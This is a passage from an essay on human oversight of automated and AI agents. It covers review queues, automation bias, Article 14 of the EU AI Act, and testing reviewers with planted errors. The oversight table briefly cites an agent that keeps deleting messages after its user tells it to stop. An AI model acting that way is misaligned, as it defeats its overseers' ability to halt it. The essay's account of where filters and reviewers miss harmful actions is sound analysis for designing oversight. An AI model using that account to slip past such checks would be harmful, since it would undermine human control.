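Another advantage of making actions reversible is that it doesn't depend on anyone catching a harmful action beforehand. If the system keeps deleted files for thirty days, a harmful deletion that both the filter and the reviewer miss is usually just a nuisance. Restricting what the agents can do has the same advantage, since an agent without access to the payroll can't alter it, however inattentive the reviewer is. But some actions, such as publishing a password, can't be undone, and an agent with very few permissions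 is not much use.

For the remaining measures, the company has to guess whether its reviewers' limits are structural or circumstantial. If it trains reviewers whose limits are structural, it pays for the course and harmful actions keep getting through. Nobody may notice for a long time, because a harmful action that was approved looks the same as a harmless one until the damage appears. The reviewer may then take the blame. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites a warning that people in such jobs can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

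The opposite mistake is to restrict reviewers who could have learned to do the job well. The company then pays for unnecessary second reviewers and delays, and its staff lose the practice that would have made them experts. But these costs appear in the accounts every month, and people complain about them, so a company is likely to discover that it has underestimated its reviewers well before it discovers that it has overestimated them. This is a good reason to assume structural limits when an action could do irreversible harm, and to relax the restrictions if tests show that people can manage more. When mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, it is more sensible to try training first.

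Kandikatla and Radeljić also propose matching the form of oversight to the risk. People would review individual decisions when the risk is medium or high, and when it is low they would monitor the system and step in if something goes wrong. Their proposal shows where a human check would be most useful, but not whether a person could carry it out. A high-risk system that makes 10,000 decisions a day needs a filter or tighter limits before a human reviewer can help much.

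### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components in certain regulated products and systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

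Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, available on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be enabled to "remain aware" that they may trust the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

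The clause on awareness is based on the assumption that people who know about automation bias can resist it, which would make the bias circumstantial. The evidence is mixed, since the training that Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested reduced only one of the two kinds of error. The stop button and the two-person rule change the task instead of relying on awareness. But both people check the same pair of faces, which the machine picked out because the faces look alike, so the second check adds less than it would if their errors were independent.

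Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names and, as far as they know, the first that any EU law has named. They think the Act is wrong to give responsibility for it to providers, or at least to providers alone. Providers control the design of the screen and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, tiredness, training and accountability, which deployers control. The Act does require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read this as including awareness of automation bias.

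They also worry that providers will only add a warning to the manual. They think that because Article 14 demands *effective* oversight, providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely. But a provider could then encourage overseers to distrust the system even when it is right. The resulting mistakes would harm both the deployer and the people whose applications or cases the overseers got wrong.

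Automation bias would be hard to prove in court. One bad decision is weak evidence, because a careful person can also agree with a machine that turns out to be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check the timestamps of an overseer's decisions for signs that she wasn't paying attention.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider counts a hiring system as fair if it selects women at 80% or more of the rate for men. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's figure. If she lets the result stand, it's unclear whether she has deferred to the machine or exercised her judgement.

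Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies it from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The regulation explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act will cover systems on the market before those dates only if their designs change significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore start selling a recruitment program to private employers in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 14, as long as it did not change the design significantly.

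The amendments also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Can a duty to oversee do harm?

Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee governments' algorithms, and argued that such policies can be worse than useless. The policies don't protect the public, because people can't do the oversight they require. But they do make a faulty or controversial algorithm look safe enough to adopt. If the algorithm fails, the agency and the company that sold it can avoid responsibility by blaming the human overseer.

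The first part of this argument is too sweeping. Green's own experiment with Yiling Chen supports it, but the hotline workers in Allegheny County are a counterexample. People can oversee some algorithms under some conditions, and a policy that merely requires "human oversight" does nothing to ensure those conditions. The second part depends on what governments would do without such policies. If they would reject the doubtful algorithms, Green is right that the policies do harm. If they would adopt them anyway without oversight, even weak oversight might be better than none.

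Green's remedy doesn't require anyone to settle this in general. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with their approval. An agency that wanted to use the review queue above would have to show that its reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions.

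Johann Laux, one of the two legal scholars who analysed Article 14, had responded to the same evidence in a 2024 article on what he calls institutionalised distrust. He accepts that overseers are unreliable, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives, but he would keep them and design institutions to allow for their failures. Democracies already do this with officials by limiting their terms, making them decide in groups, requiring them to give reasons and letting courts review their decisions. A company could similarly rotate its reviewers, have more than one of them decide serious cases, and let people appeal decisions.

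The two proposals are compatible, since Green's check mostly comes before an agency adopts an algorithm and Laux's checks continue while it is in use. Both proposals are expensive. Laux's proposal also depends on the extra people making different mistakes from the first ones, and on each of them still feeling responsible for the decision.

### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of effective oversight. It was written by researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law who met at a seminar in 2025. By its definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough. The paper lists three conditions for monitoring a system and two for intervening in it. Many of the failures researchers have found in overseers are failures to meet one of these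 five conditions.

| Condition | A failure | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer has the relevant information | A user approves a script called "setup" without seeing its contents | Show what the script will change |
| She notices the signs of trouble | Radar operators miss more signals after half an hour | Short watches and regular breaks |
| She interprets the signs correctly | Doctors take a positive X-ray to mean a 75% chance of cancer | State the chance directly, or train her |
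| She has the authority, skill and willingness to act | A user approves a request in order to get back to her own work | Give the job to someone whose main task it is |
| The intervention works | An agent goes on deleting messages after its user tells it to stop | A stop control that doesn't depend on the agent |

The list is useful because different conditions call for different remedies. Training may help someone interpret a warning, but it can't help if she never receives it. Only the third condition is mainly about judgement, which suggests that an organisation should check the other four before it concludes that its overseers judge badly.

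Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. The reviewer decides on actions in the queue one by one, in real time. An engineer looks at several weeks of results, finds which harmful actions the filter misses, and changes the filter. A compliance officer checks that both of them meet the company's legal obligations and can insist on changes. The engineer has more time than the reviewer and can see patterns across thousands of cases that nobody could see in one.

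The group applied its framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis by filling in a template for each. The hiring example showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which is a danger in any two-person rule. These were paper exercises, so they don't show that organisations using the framework prevent more harm. The group also accepts that people may be unable to supervise systems of many interacting agents in real time. Such systems may need limits built in before deployment.

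### Nudging people or teaching them

Governments face the same choice when they try to improve ordinary citizens' decisions. In 2008 Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the "nudge", which steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option. Automatic enrolment in a pension is the best-known example. Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argued in 2017 that governments should pay more attention to "boosts", which build people's competence, for example by teaching them to translate percentages into natural frequencies. There is good reason to prefer nudges if biases are structural and boosts if they are circumstantial.

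A nudge can be very effective at the one thing it targets. When a large American company began enrolling new employees automatically in its retirement savings plan, participation among recent recruits was 86%, compared with 49% under the old system, as Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001. But most of them stayed at the default contribution of 3% of pay, including some who would probably have chosen to save more. Most nudges have much smaller effects. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found in 2022 that trials in academic journals raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average, while trials by two large American nudge units, including unpublished ones, raised it by 1.4.

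The evidence on teaching is equally mixed. In 2014 Daniel Fernandes and two colleagues reviewed 201 studies of financial literacy and education, and found that education explained only 0.1% of the differences in people's financial behaviour. In 2022 Tim Kaiser and colleagues analysed 76 randomised experiments and found that financial education improved both knowledge and behaviour, with no sign that the effects faded quickly. So neither side can claim that only its own method works reliably.

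One can tell a nudge from a boost by whether its effect lasts after the intervention ends. If people go back to their old choices once the default changes, they learned nothing from the nudge. With a boost, people should keep using what they learned after the course ends.

An approval screen that selects "refuse" by default for dangerous actions is a nudge, and a course on reading scripts is a boost. Critics often object that nudges interfere with people's choices about their own lives. This objection is weaker for an overseer, who has accepted a job and whose mistakes mostly hurt others. But her job is to disagree with the system when it is wrong, and the company that built the system may also design her screen. If the company makes "approve" the easiest button to press, it nudges her towards not doing her job. Training protects her better against this, because she can use what she has learned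 whatever the screen looks like.

### Testing the overseers

An organisation can measure how well its overseers catch errors by planting known ones. Airport software routinely adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards whether she spotted it. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands used the same idea. Without planted errors, the organisation sees only the harmful actions that somebody caught or that caused obvious damage. Random checks are unlikely to find the rest. In the review queue, only one of the 9,800 actions that the filter lets through is harmful, so checking 200 of them would give a 2% chance of finding it.

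A handful of planted errors is too few to measure the reviewer's catch rate precisely. If she stops 16 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. If she stops 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. Planting five a day for twenty working days would provide the hundred and take about twelve minutes a day. It would also raise the share of errors in her queue from 4.5% to almost 7%, and telling her the results would give her the feedback that most overseers lack.

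The organisation must also count how many harmless actions a reviewer stops, because someone who refuses everything would catch every planted error. Suppose one reviewer stops 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, while another stops 90% and 25%. In a day's queue, the second stops about one more harmful action and 38 more harmless ones. The second reviewer is worse at telling the two kinds apart. On the standard model of detection, if she stopped only 5% of harmless actions, as the first reviewer does, she would catch only 62% of harmful ones. If a training course turned the first reviewer into the second, an organisation that counted only planted errors would judge the course a success.

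The organisation can measure how noisy a reviewer's decisions are by showing her the same case twice, some weeks apart. To measure automation bias, it can give her cases in which the machine's recommendation is wrong and give a colleague the same cases without any recommendation. If the colleague gets 90% of them right and she gets 60%, the recommendation is probably misleading her. The difference could also be one of skill, so they should swap roles on another set of cases. The organisation should plant some errors before the filter, to test the filter and the reviewer together. It should also press the stop button from time to time, when this is safe, to check that the system stops.

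These tests can also show whether a limit is circumstantial in a particular job. The organisation can give reviewers twice as long on randomly chosen days, or provide previews on some days and not on others. If reviewers catch no more with twice the time, lack of time was not limiting them. The results are unlikely to settle a debate in psychology, but an organisation only needs to know which change helps its own staff.

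Planted errors have weaknesses too. People can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and these may be easier to spot than real ones. Reviewers who know about the tests may take more care than usual, or dismiss a real emergency as another test. Gaube and colleagues warn that the legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into measurable criteria, and that standard methods of evaluation may miss much of what matters. For example, a reviewer who catches most planted errors might still fail to notice that a hiring system was unfair.

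### Who oversees the designers?

The people who design oversight have the same limits as the people who carry it out. They must estimate how often a filter will fail and how carefully reviewers will read, and they can be overconfident about both. The specialists who predicted the results of the Nairobi experiment greatly overestimated how much bonuses would help, even though such judgements are close to their professional work. A designer who has never seen a disaster may conclude that her system prevents them. She may also work for a company that profits from quick approvals.

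Appointing someone to oversee the designers only repeats the problem if that person judges in the same way from the same information. But designers have an easier task than reviewers in several ways. They make a few decisions over months instead of hundreds in a day, and they can calculate on paper, consult others and change their minds. Planted errors also give them regular feedback on whether the arrangement works. Without planted errors, that feedback would come mainly from accidents.

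Designers can still ignore bad results or choose easy tests. An outsider who plants the errors and publishes the catch rates would make both harder. She doesn't need to judge risk better than the designers do, because she is counting how many known errors got through. If agencies had to supply these figures, the reviewers in Green's democratic review would have something definite to examine. They would still have to decide whether stopping seven harmful actions out of ten is good enough, and whether the tests plant the right errors.
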